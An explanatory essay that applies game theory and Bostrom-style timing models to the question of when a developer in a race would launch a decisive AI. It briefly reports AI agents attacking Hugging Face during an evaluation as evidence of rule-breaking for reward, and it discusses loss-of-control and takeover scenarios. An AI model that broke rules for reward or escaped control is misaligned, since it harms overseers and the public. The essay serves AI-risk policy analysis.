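# Mutual destruction and the race to a decisive AI: when would a first mover launch?

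## What choice does each player face?

In a race to a decisive AI, two or more developers, either companies or states, compete to be the first to build an artificial intelligence so capable that it gives its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else. Writers on the subject usually mean the United States and China, or the few leading firms. They call the system either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches capable people at most mental work, or superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds them. The developers know that such a system might escape human control, and research on preventing that takes time.

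The hard choice comes late in the race, when one developer has finished or nearly finished its system, its safety researchers are still finding faults, and a rival is close behind. The developer can deploy the system now or hold it back to make it safer, but every month it spends on safety gives the rival another month to catch up.

### Building, launching and losing control

A decisive AI is a system that would give its owner an advantage no rival could undo. The word "decisive" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage". According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, he meant enough technological superiority "to achieve complete world domination". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) prefer "decisive military advantage". They require the system to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep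 up with a gradual one. It must also overcome nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still threaten a nuclear reply has not yet lost.

Katzke and Futerman use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what the system does, even when it acts in ways they never intended. The system need not be hostile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry most about a system that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, such as by using up resources they need.

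Building such a system and launching it are separate acts. Launching means putting the finished system to use with enough freedom of action that nobody can reverse the result. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes two phases, one that lasts until a general AI is technically ready to deploy and then a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it at scale. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest early in the pause, when researchers can first study the real system. The months just after the system is finished are therefore the most valuable for safety work, but they are also when a nervous developer is most tempted to launch.

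The two acts are harder to separate in practice. Bostrom concedes that a launch may be a series of partial deployments rather than a single event, though he thinks the simpler picture still captures the structure. Harm can also come before a launch. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026), a firm whose capabilities have outpaced safety research stays in danger even while it pauses development. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while undergoing an evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite the attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Most of the formal work nevertheless treats launch as one irreversible step, and the payoffs below are based on the same assumption.

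### Three outcomes and seven symbols

At any moment, a player compares three possibilities: it launches first, a rival launches first, or nobody launches yet. Most of the notation comes from a financial economics model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025).

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| V | prize | what a safe decisive system is worth to the first to launch it |
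| D | shared catastrophe | the loss each player suffers if a launched system escapes control, whoever launched it |
| π | chance of safety | the probability that a system launched now stays under control |
| λ | rate of safety progress | how fast the remaining risk, 1 − π, shrinks per year |
| S | loser's share | the part of the prize that goes to the player who comes second; zero when the winner takes all |
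| I | cost of launching | what the player who launches spends to do so |
| h | rival's launch rate | how likely, per year, a player thinks a rival is to launch before it does |

In Tan's model, the player who launches first expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The first term is its expected share of the prize if the system behaves, the second is the expected loss from catastrophe if it does not, and I is the cost of launching. The player who comes second expects SπV − (1 − π)D. It avoids the cost I and gets only the loser's share of the prize, but it bears the full catastrophe.

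If nobody launches, no one wins or loses anything today, and safety improves. Tan writes the chance of safety as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the number of years of safety research, so each year of research adds less safety than the last. At λ = 0.5, each year removes about 39% of the remaining risk, and a developer starting with no safety research needs a little under four years to reach π = 0.85.

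The figure of 0.85 comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which gives a state that races a 15% chance of catastrophe. The estimate is based on surveys of AI researchers, which the paper admits are shaky evidence, but it is good enough for an example. Suppose the prize and the loss from catastrophe are both 100, the cost of launching is 5 and the loser's share is zero. Launching first is then worth 85 − 15 − 5 = 65, and a rival's launch at the same level of safety is worth −15 to the player who comes second. A player who waits a year and finds that nobody has moved can launch at π ≈ 0.91, which is worth about 77. If the loser's share is 0.2 instead of zero, coming second is worth 2.

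The difference between the 77 and the −15 comes from the rival, and h measures a player's belief about the rival, which may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while American politicians speak as if the race were under way. A government that overestimates h will act on that mistake.

D also varies with the player. For the profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only loss from a disaster is both firms' future profits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the players are states. The loss from a catastrophe is expressed relative to the value of a safe win and can exceed it, since the collapse of civilisation would outweigh any strategic gain.

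### The games

Each player's best choice depends on what the other does, which makes this a problem for game theory. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. In this table and those that follow, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player named on the left.

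| | Friend goes to shop B (friend's favourite) | Friend goes to shop A (your favourite) |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to shop A** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **You go to shop B** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both friends to be at shop A, and also for both to be at shop B, because in either case neither has a reason to leave. Game theory does not determine which of the two they will reach.

The usual argument for racing is based on a harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument in order to dispute it. If both players hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets something between 0 and 3, shown as 1 in the table.

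| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by racing whatever the rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they waited. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and each side has little reason to trust the other's promise to wait, because either would gain by breaking it.

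The dilemma disappears if both players prefer racing together to being careful together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which, in any single round, two players who both cut corners earn 2 each and two careful players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock. But the risk of ruin builds up over the rounds, and it can leave both players worse off than if they had been careful. Two players who are careful throughout expect 59 each. Two who always cut corners expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, which is less than 59 once the risk of ruin passes about 13%.

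Katzke and Futerman contend that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game. They argue that racing brings a danger of war, a danger of losing control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so that a state confident of its rival's restraint would rather hold back too. Their payoffs are these:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
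| **Player races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival waits, a player earns 10 by waiting and 2 by racing. If the rival races, the player earns 0 by waiting and 1 by racing. This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among learning machines, says that players defect out of fear in a stag hunt, but out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance can therefore be enough to stop a player who is only afraid from defecting, while a greedy player must also face a penalty.

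Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts from the game in its title. According to Tan, they find that it turns into one where mutual restraint can hold once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan objects that they model the choice before a race begins. In his own model, the race is under way, the rival is already accelerating, and the player decides only when to launch.

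Preemption belongs to that later stage. It means launching early only so as not to be beaten to it. With the numbers from the example above, and only one player's payoffs shown:

| | Rival will hold off all year | Rival is about to launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch today** | 65 | 65 |
| **Wait a year, then launch** | 77 | −15 |

A player who is sure that its rival will hold off waits and gets 77. A player who expects the rival to launch tomorrow launches today and gets 65. This player is not acting out of greed, since it would have preferred to wait. Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" more broadly, for every case in which a race is the only stable outcome, including the prisoner's dilemma.

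### Retaliation and accident

The phrase "mutual destruction" comes from nuclear strategy, where a state that strikes first must expect its victim to retaliate with whatever weapons survive. Each side can make its retaliation more certain, and both superpowers eventually saw the value of doing so. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to weapons that a first strike could not reliably destroy.

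Tan puts the nuclear standoff into the same symbols, with π as the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. A state that holds its fire survives, for a payoff of roughly zero. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D still at 100, I still at 5, and a one-in-ten chance of disarming the enemy, the prize would have to exceed 950. Doubling D raises that threshold to 1,850. Deterrence works here because a state is safe if both sides wait, but probably not if it strikes.

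In the AI race, the harm comes from the launcher's own system, not from retaliation. If the system escapes control, it ruins both the player who launched it and the player who waited, which is why the waiting player in the example loses 15 despite doing nothing. If the launch succeeds, the advantage is by definition decisive, so the loser cannot strike back. Hunter Ash, a commentator whom *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes in order to disagree with him, concludes, "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." He is right about retaliation, but he leaves out the accident, in which one player launches and everybody loses.

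The source of the danger also changes what a player has to estimate. Nuclear planners can count the other side's missiles and submarines, but an AI developer has to judge the safety of its own system. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A developer that overrates its own safety work will be less deterred than it should be, and it has no enemy arsenal to check its estimate against. The rival also can't make an accident more likely as a warning. It can threaten to attack the project before the launch, but that is the old kind of deterrence.

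### The question in late 2026

No existing AI system is known to be decisive. Rendall and colleagues call superintelligent AI "only a theoretical possibility" for now. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They also note that many now expect general AI within a decade.

Companies and governments are already arguing over this choice. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking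 the US government to back an international effort to create the tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work during the year. Pressure to speed up is at least as strong. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach general AI first, and President Trump's slogan is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Fudenberg and Koh, firms that say they want to slow down may be held back by the thought that a rival will press ahead if they do.

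## When would a developer with no rival launch?

Without a rival, a developer only has to decide whether another year of safety research is worth the delay. In the earlier example, where the risk of disaster today is 15%, launching now is worth 65 and launching in a year about 77. If the developer valued later payoffs as much as earlier ones, it would wait for ever, since each year brings π closer to 1. If it instead values a payoff a year away 5% less than the same payoff today, it does best to wait about two and a half years, until the risk has fallen to about 4%, because after that the loss from another year's delay exceeds the gain in safety.

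Under this stopping rule, a single developer waits as long as another year of research removes more expected loss than the delay causes. The rule is hard to apply because the loss from delay depends on whose losses the developer counts.

### The patient and the surgeon

Bostrom counts the lives lost while a developer waits. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence under human control could develop medicine to prevent most of those deaths. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by refusing to play. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill him before long. He has a reason to wait if a better surgeon may soon be available, but he can't wait indefinitely.

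Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count the future generations who will never be born if humanity dies out, and he leaves that analysis for later work.

His first model offers only two options, launching now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a safe launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone and p is the risk of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%.

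The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If a safe launch added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would drop to 33%. Bostrom told commenters that he picked the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, and that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable.

### How long to wait

In the second model, the developer chooses when to launch. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, which adds 28 years of expected life per person (2% of 1,400). Counting the year itself, the gain is about 29 years. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and so losing an 80% chance of 1,400 more years, an expected loss of 28 years. Waiting is therefore barely worthwhile. If the risk today is 50%, waiting a year gains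 71 years and loses 17.5, while at 10% it gains 15 and loses 31.5.

Gain and cost balance at the risk

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the yearly chance of death before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the chance after a safe one (1/1,400). Above p* the developer waits, and below it the developer launches. Removing 10% of the risk a year corresponds to λ ≈ 0.105, which puts p* at about 19%.

The table gives p* for several rates of safety progress, followed by Bostrom's best waiting times for three levels of starting risk. The 31.4-year entry corrects a misprint in his paper that a commenter found by rerunning the model.

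| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

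Very slow and very fast progress in reducing risk both favour an early launch. When research removes only 1% of the risk a year, a developer facing a 50% risk would gain about 8 years of expected life by waiting a year but lose 17.5, so it launches immediately. When research removes 90% a year, the risk falls to 1% in under two years, and further waiting could remove little more. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. The slow developer launches with a 50% risk of killing everyone, while the fast one launches a system that is probably safe, so an early launch date is weak evidence of recklessness.

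If the model gives a three-year wait today, it will give a two-year wait next year, because research will have lowered the risk in the meantime. One commenter suspected that it would instead give three years again each year and postpone the launch forever, because it covers only the people alive at the time. Bostrom does see a similar danger in real institutions. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to delay the launch.

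### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Bostrom then discounts the future at 3% a year, which makes 1,400 years worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years people can expect anyway worth about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice the alternative, down from 35 times. If safety never improved, a developer would refuse any risk above about 44%, compared with 97% before.

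He next supposes that life after a safe launch is twice as good as life today, which means people lose more by waiting. There is still a limit to the risk worth taking immediately, however good that life becomes, because a better future also gives people more reason to survive to see it. With 3% discounting and research removing 10% of the risk a year, launching at a risk above 34% would not be justified even if that future were infinitely good.

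The last change accounts for people's aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, so Bostrom values each extra year less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, 10% removed a year | 50% risk, 10% removed a year | 50% risk, 1% removed a year |
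|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| Future discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Cautious about risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

With moderate safety progress, changing the discount rate shifts the wait before launch by only a few years. With slow progress, the wait ranges from zero to 29 years depending on the discount rate. The risk left at launch can be very high. In the cautious version, a developer that starts with a 50% risk launches at 20.6% if research removes 10% of the risk a year, and at 47.9% if it removes 1%.

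### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In practice, safety research doesn't advance at a constant rate, and a developer can't launch a system before it is built. Bostrom's later models put numbers on his two phases, the years before the system is ready and the pause after it. In his scenarios, research removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about 3.6 months, before falling to 25% for the following year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

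At those rates, the first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk by about half, and the next five years, at 5% a year, cut what remains by less than a quarter. The best time to launch is therefore often just as progress slows. If the system were ready today and research followed the slower path, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

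Bostrom also lets the developer speed up the first phase. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, research removes 5% of the risk a year in the meantime, and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If the developer could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come 8.7 years sooner than if the developer built at the normal pace and launched without pausing. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works because a year of research reduces risk more once the system is finished, and people die of ordinary causes in both phases.

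The advice to hurry depends on the jump in safety progress being real. Researchers could make faster progress by studying the real system and using its abilities in their own work, but the 70% is an assumption, and Bostrom offers no measurement to support it. The plan also fails if the developer hurries and then cannot pause. Bostrom writes that a front-runner could use its lead to pause for safety work, but only until a competitor catches up. He puts current leads at a few months, while many of the pauses he finds best last more than a year.

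A developer that can run safety tests can decide when to launch based on the results. In this version of the model, the developer doesn't know its system's starting risk and considers seven values between 1% and 99% equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If the system is ready today and later progress is slow, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is faster, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The developer expects to do better with tests in both cases, because it launches early when the results are good and waits longer when they are bad. The tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably tell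 a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### Other medicine, and other people's lives

Bostrom's estimate of the harm from delay assumes that people will keep dying at roughly today's rate until a launch. Several commenters on his post replied that life might be extended without superintelligence. One proposed cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them, as a chance at long life that doesn't put everyone else at risk. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thought it somewhat likely that existing methods already preserve people well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone signs up for them. He thought longevity treatments would be easier to spread. Research on them has been slow, but he saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed it up.

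In his tables, a medical breakthrough that cut ordinary deaths to the rate he expects after a safe launch would lengthen the best pause from 6.3 years to 18 for a developer facing an 80% risk, but leave it at 1.3 years for one facing a 20% risk. These figures assume that the system is ready today and that later safety progress is slow. Another commenter complained that he gives no probability for such a breakthrough. The complaint is strongest when the starting risk is high, because the best pause changes most there.

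In the models, everyone also gets the long life. If only the very rich received it, average life expectancy would barely rise and the case for accepting a high risk would fail. Bostrom mentions that the country or company that launches might gain more than others, but he leaves the question of who benefits out of his paper.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only his own life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that a developer should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. When a commenter made a related point, Bostrom answered that one can work out how a choice affects people without settling who should make it. He added that the processes that decide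 the outcome probably won't be morally ideal or fully legitimate. His answer defends the calculation, but it doesn't show that a developer has the right to act on the result.

A third commenter pointed out that, in expected life-years, the first model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the second bargain, which makes the first harder to accept. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the odds match, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. His reply explains why someone might reject only the second bargain, but it doesn't make the first attractive.

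Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He guesses, without citing a survey, that people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He worries more that politicians will take the numbers literally, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does write in the paper that its models imply no particular policy. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of speed, he conceded that this was plausible.

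### Whose interests count

Leaving out future generations changes the answer more than any other assumption. One commenter on Bostrom's post reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait would lower their life expectancy from about 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Every wait in the basic table grew by at least four years.

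Bostrom defended the narrower view as one part of a fuller moral position, which he does not claim to hold as a whole. He also argued that governments act more as if they served living citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. A commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. That seems right, and in the rerun even a little concern for future people is enough to change the date.

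An earlier and simpler model, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, evaluates the launch from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. The goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives to have a safe superintelligence. Ordinary deaths don't count, because new generations replace the people who die. Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered disease. If those carry a yearly extinction risk b, the best time to launch is when the risk from the system has fallen to b/(b + λ). Bostrom's own threshold has almost the same form, with an individual's yearly chance of death in place of b.

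With λ = 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on whose danger goes into the formula:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Highest acceptable launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | about 1% |
| A government that fears its own destruction | 1% | about 9% |
| An average person alive today | 2.5% | about 19% |

The yearly dangers in the first two rows are illustrative, but the ordering doesn't depend on them. A government can be destroyed in a war that humanity survives, so waiting is more dangerous for the government than for humanity, and the government will accept a riskier launch. It can therefore launch too soon for everyone else even if it judges the risk correctly.

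Sharing safety research may even make matters worse when the actor is selfish. Suppose a published technique cuts the risk of a launch from 12% to 5%. The government in the table would have waited at 12%, but it launches at 5%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is about 1%. The technique still made the world safer if the government would otherwise have launched once the risk fell to 9%. But if other countries would have used the extra time to negotiate a longer wait, publishing the technique may have taken away that chance.

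## How likely must a rival's launch be before waiting stops paying?

A rival gives a developer another reason to hurry. In the earlier example, launching today is worth 65, launching in a year about 77, and coming second −15. Waiting the full year therefore gains 12 if the rival doesn't launch, but a rival's launch would lower the outcome by 92, from 77 to −15. Waiting is better only if the chance of that launch is below about 13% (12/92). But a developer rarely has to commit to waiting a year. It can wait a week, look at what the rival is doing and decide again, so what matters is how high the risk of a rival's launch must be before waiting even one more week is a mistake.

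### The launch rule

Tan's thresholds for launching don't include the rate h at which a rival launches, but adding h to his payoffs is enough to work out when waiting stops being worthwhile. The rule below is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the winner takes everything (S = 0) and that the player values a payoff next year as much as the same payoff today.

Launching now is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. If the rival launches first, the player expects −(1 − π_r)D, where π_r is the chance that the rival's system stays under control.

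Research raises π at a rate of λ(1 − π) a year. Every gain in π makes the prize more likely and the catastrophe less likely by the same amount, so waiting adds λ(1 − π)(V + D) a year to the value of launching.

A player who waits risks the rival launching first, which happens at rate h. The player then loses the difference between the payoffs from launching first and coming second, which is πV − I + D(π − π_r).

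Waiting stops paying when the expected loss overtakes the gain. The player launches once

h > λ(1 − π)(V + D) / (πV − I + D(π − π_r)).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It falls as research goes on, because a player with a safer system has less to gain from further research and more to lose by coming second. A player that finds it too dangerous to wait one more week can therefore expect waiting to look worse in later weeks, unless something lowers h, such as a rival visibly stopping.

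A yearly rate of h gives a 1 − e^(−h) chance that the rival launches within a year, so a rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance and a rate of 1 means 63%. The rate can exceed 1, which means that the player expects the rival to launch in less than a year.

### A careful rival and a careless one

Suppose the prize is worth 4, the cost of launching is 1, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for each player. The value of λ is still 0.5, and the system is already at π = 0.8.

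If the rival's system is equally safe, another year's research is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 24 = 2.4 at today's rate of progress, and coming second lowers the player's expected payoff by 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2. The threshold is 2.4/2.2, or about 1.1 launches a year, so the player should wait unless it puts the chance of a rival's launch within the year above 66%. If D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 40, the threshold rises to 2.0, or an 86% chance. A larger D makes each improvement in safety worth more but doesn't change the loss from coming second, because the player suffers the same expected catastrophe whoever launches.

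Suppose the player thinks the rival's system has only a 60% chance of staying under control. The rival's launch is then more dangerous, so the loss from coming second rises from 2.2 to 6.2 at D = 20 and to 10.2 at D = 40. The thresholds fall to about 0.39 and 0.43, equivalent to a 32% and a 35% chance that the rival launches within a year. Doubling D, the size of the catastrophe, therefore raises the threshold chance by three percentage points. However large D grows, the threshold never passes 0.5, a 39% chance.

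The table shows how likely a rival must be to launch within the year before the player launches, with the player's own system still at π = 0.8.

| Rival's chance of safety | D = 0 | D = 20 | D = 40 | D without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (equally safe) | 17% | 66% | 86% | never launches yet |
| 0.7 | 17% | 44% | 51% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 32% | 35% | 39% |

Fear of a shared catastrophe gives a player a strong reason to wait if it thinks its rival is equally careful, but that reason loses most of its force if it thinks the rival is careless. A player that puts D at 20 and sees a 50% chance that its rival will launch within the year waits in the top row and launches in the other two.

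The 39% ceiling comes from weighing the safety gained by waiting against the danger that a careless rival launches first. At π = 0.8, research makes the player's system about 10 percentage points safer each year, while the rival's system would be 20 points less safe than the player's. A year of waiting therefore reduces the danger only if h is below one half. A developer that cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would follow this rule, as long as its own launch would stop the rival's. If h were above one half, it would knowingly launch a system with a one-in-five chance of ruining everyone. Facing an equally careful rival, the same developer would never launch early, because it would gain nothing by being first.

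Given the rival's launch rate, the rule also gives the risk that a player accepts when it launches. In the next table, an equally careful rival improves its system in step with the player, and a careless rival stays at 60%.

| Chance that the rival launches within a year | Careful rival, D = 20 | Careful rival, D = 40 | Careless rival, D = 20 | Careless rival, D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
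| 25% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 17% | 16% |
| 50% | 14% | 8.4% | 27% | 25% |

Doubling the harm from a catastrophe nearly halves the accepted risk when the rival is careful but barely changes it when the rival is careless. If a player is certain that the rival's system would escape control, and the cost of launching is small, V and D drop out of the rule and the player launches once its own risk has fallen to h/(h + λ). This is the previous section's formula for humanity as a whole, with the rival's launch replacing nuclear war and engineered disease. A 10% yearly chance that the rival launches is then enough to justify launching at a 17% risk.

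### The saviour premium

Tan calls the extra term, D(π − π_r), the "saviour premium". It is what a player gains, beyond the prize, by keeping a less careful rival from launching. In the worked example, it is 4 when D = 20, equal to the prize.

He then asks how large the prize must be for launching to beat coming second. With equally safe players, the threshold is I/π, or 1.25 in the example. If the rival has only a 60% chance of launching safely, it is (I − D(π − π_r))/π, or −3.75, so the player would rather launch first even if winning had some negative value. Because this threshold falls as D rises, Tan concludes that the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race if they also distrust their rivals' safety work.

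The launch rule supports only part of this. The premium does bring the launch forward a great deal, but among players who distrust their rival equally, the more frightened one still waits slightly longer, with a threshold of 0.43 against 0.39. Tan's conclusion fits a player that expects its rival to launch immediately, because he compares launching with coming second at a single moment. That comparison leaves out what another month of research would add, which is also more valuable when D is larger. In the example, a larger catastrophe hastens the launch only if the player gives the rival's system less than a 25% chance of staying under control, and even then by very little.

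Tan names three company heads who, on his account, justify racing in this way. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to the misaligned systems he expected from OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman has held that democratic AGI led by the United States is the only hedge against authoritarian AGI. Tan cites no speech or document for any of these arguments. Musk's is the closest to the saviour premium, since it concerns whose system would be safer. Altman's concerns who would hold the prize, and so how bad it is to come second. Amodei's requires Anthropic to be among the leaders, which is possible without being the first to launch a decisive system.

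*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed that he would prefer a pause, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men were describing a player that would wait if h were low but doesn't believe that it is, and neither answer depends on the speaker's company being the safest.

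A developer can be correct in believing that its own system is safer. Tan suggests that companies which spend different amounts on safety research would end up with different values of π, which would make one of them the better launcher. But two rivals can't both be safer than each other. If each puts itself at 80% and the other at 60%, both use the threshold of 0.39, although two equally safe players would both have waited up to 1.1. Tan connects the problem to the "unilateralist's curse", a term Bostrom and colleagues introduced in 2016. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, the one that most overrates the step takes it. In a race to launch, the developer with the most favorable view of its own safety work has the lowest threshold.

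### The economics of moving first

Economists were studying this choice in the early 1980s, with new machines and patents instead of AI. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) models a firm deciding when to adopt a cost-saving innovation. Adoption costs less the longer the firm takes to adopt, but a rival that adopts first can profit at its expense. Firms in the model fix their adoption dates in advance and cannot react to each other.

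Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms react to each other. Suppose both plan to adopt on a date when being first is worth more than being second. Either can do better by adopting the day before, so the other plans to adopt the day before that, and the date gets earlier until the two positions are worth the same. By then, the threat of preemption has eliminated the gains from waiting. In the worked example with equally safe players, this reasoning would lead to a launch as early as π = 0.25, where the risk of ruin is 75%. But if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms adopting late is also an equilibrium. The equal-payoff result holds for two firms and does not extend to larger numbers.

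*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) introduces the rival's launch rate. Two firms can each start a research project aimed at the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Once one firm has started, it makes the discovery at a constant rate h, and the other discounts the future at its usual interest rate plus h. A rival with a rate of 0.39 makes a firm behave as if interest rates had risen by 39 percentage points. If whoever moved first were certain to win the patent, waiting would have no value and each firm would invest as soon as it expected any profit.

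A patent race is still milder than the race to a decisive AI. A firm that loses a patent race gets nothing, so no firm would invest at an expected loss merely to avoid losing. In the worked example with D = 20, launching at π = 0.8 is worth −1.8 to the player, but if an equally safe rival launches instead, the player expects −4. The player may therefore prefer to launch at an expected loss rather than let the rival launch.

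Weeds also found that, because starting a project provokes a rival to start too, both firms may hold off, sometimes for longer than a firm with no competitor would. She compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish. The firms may still rush even when this patient outcome is possible. Weeds calls this "attack as a means of defence" and considers it somewhat irrational, because both would earn more by holding off together. Her argument applies better to building a decisive AI than to launching it, because a rival can respond to a new data centre but can't usefully respond to a safe launch.

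The closest published result to the launch rule is in Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011). Two firms each improve a secret invention by random steps and choose when to patent it. Each patents once its invention is good enough that the loss from being beaten, multiplied by its likelihood, balances the net gain from holding out for a further improvement. The illustration above takes h as given, whereas Hopenhayn and Squintani derive it from what each firm can infer about the other. Each firm knows only that its rival has not yet filed. As months pass, the rival has had longer to make progress, so the firm grows more afraid of being beaten and settles for a lesser invention. In terms of the launch rule, h rises over time even without news.

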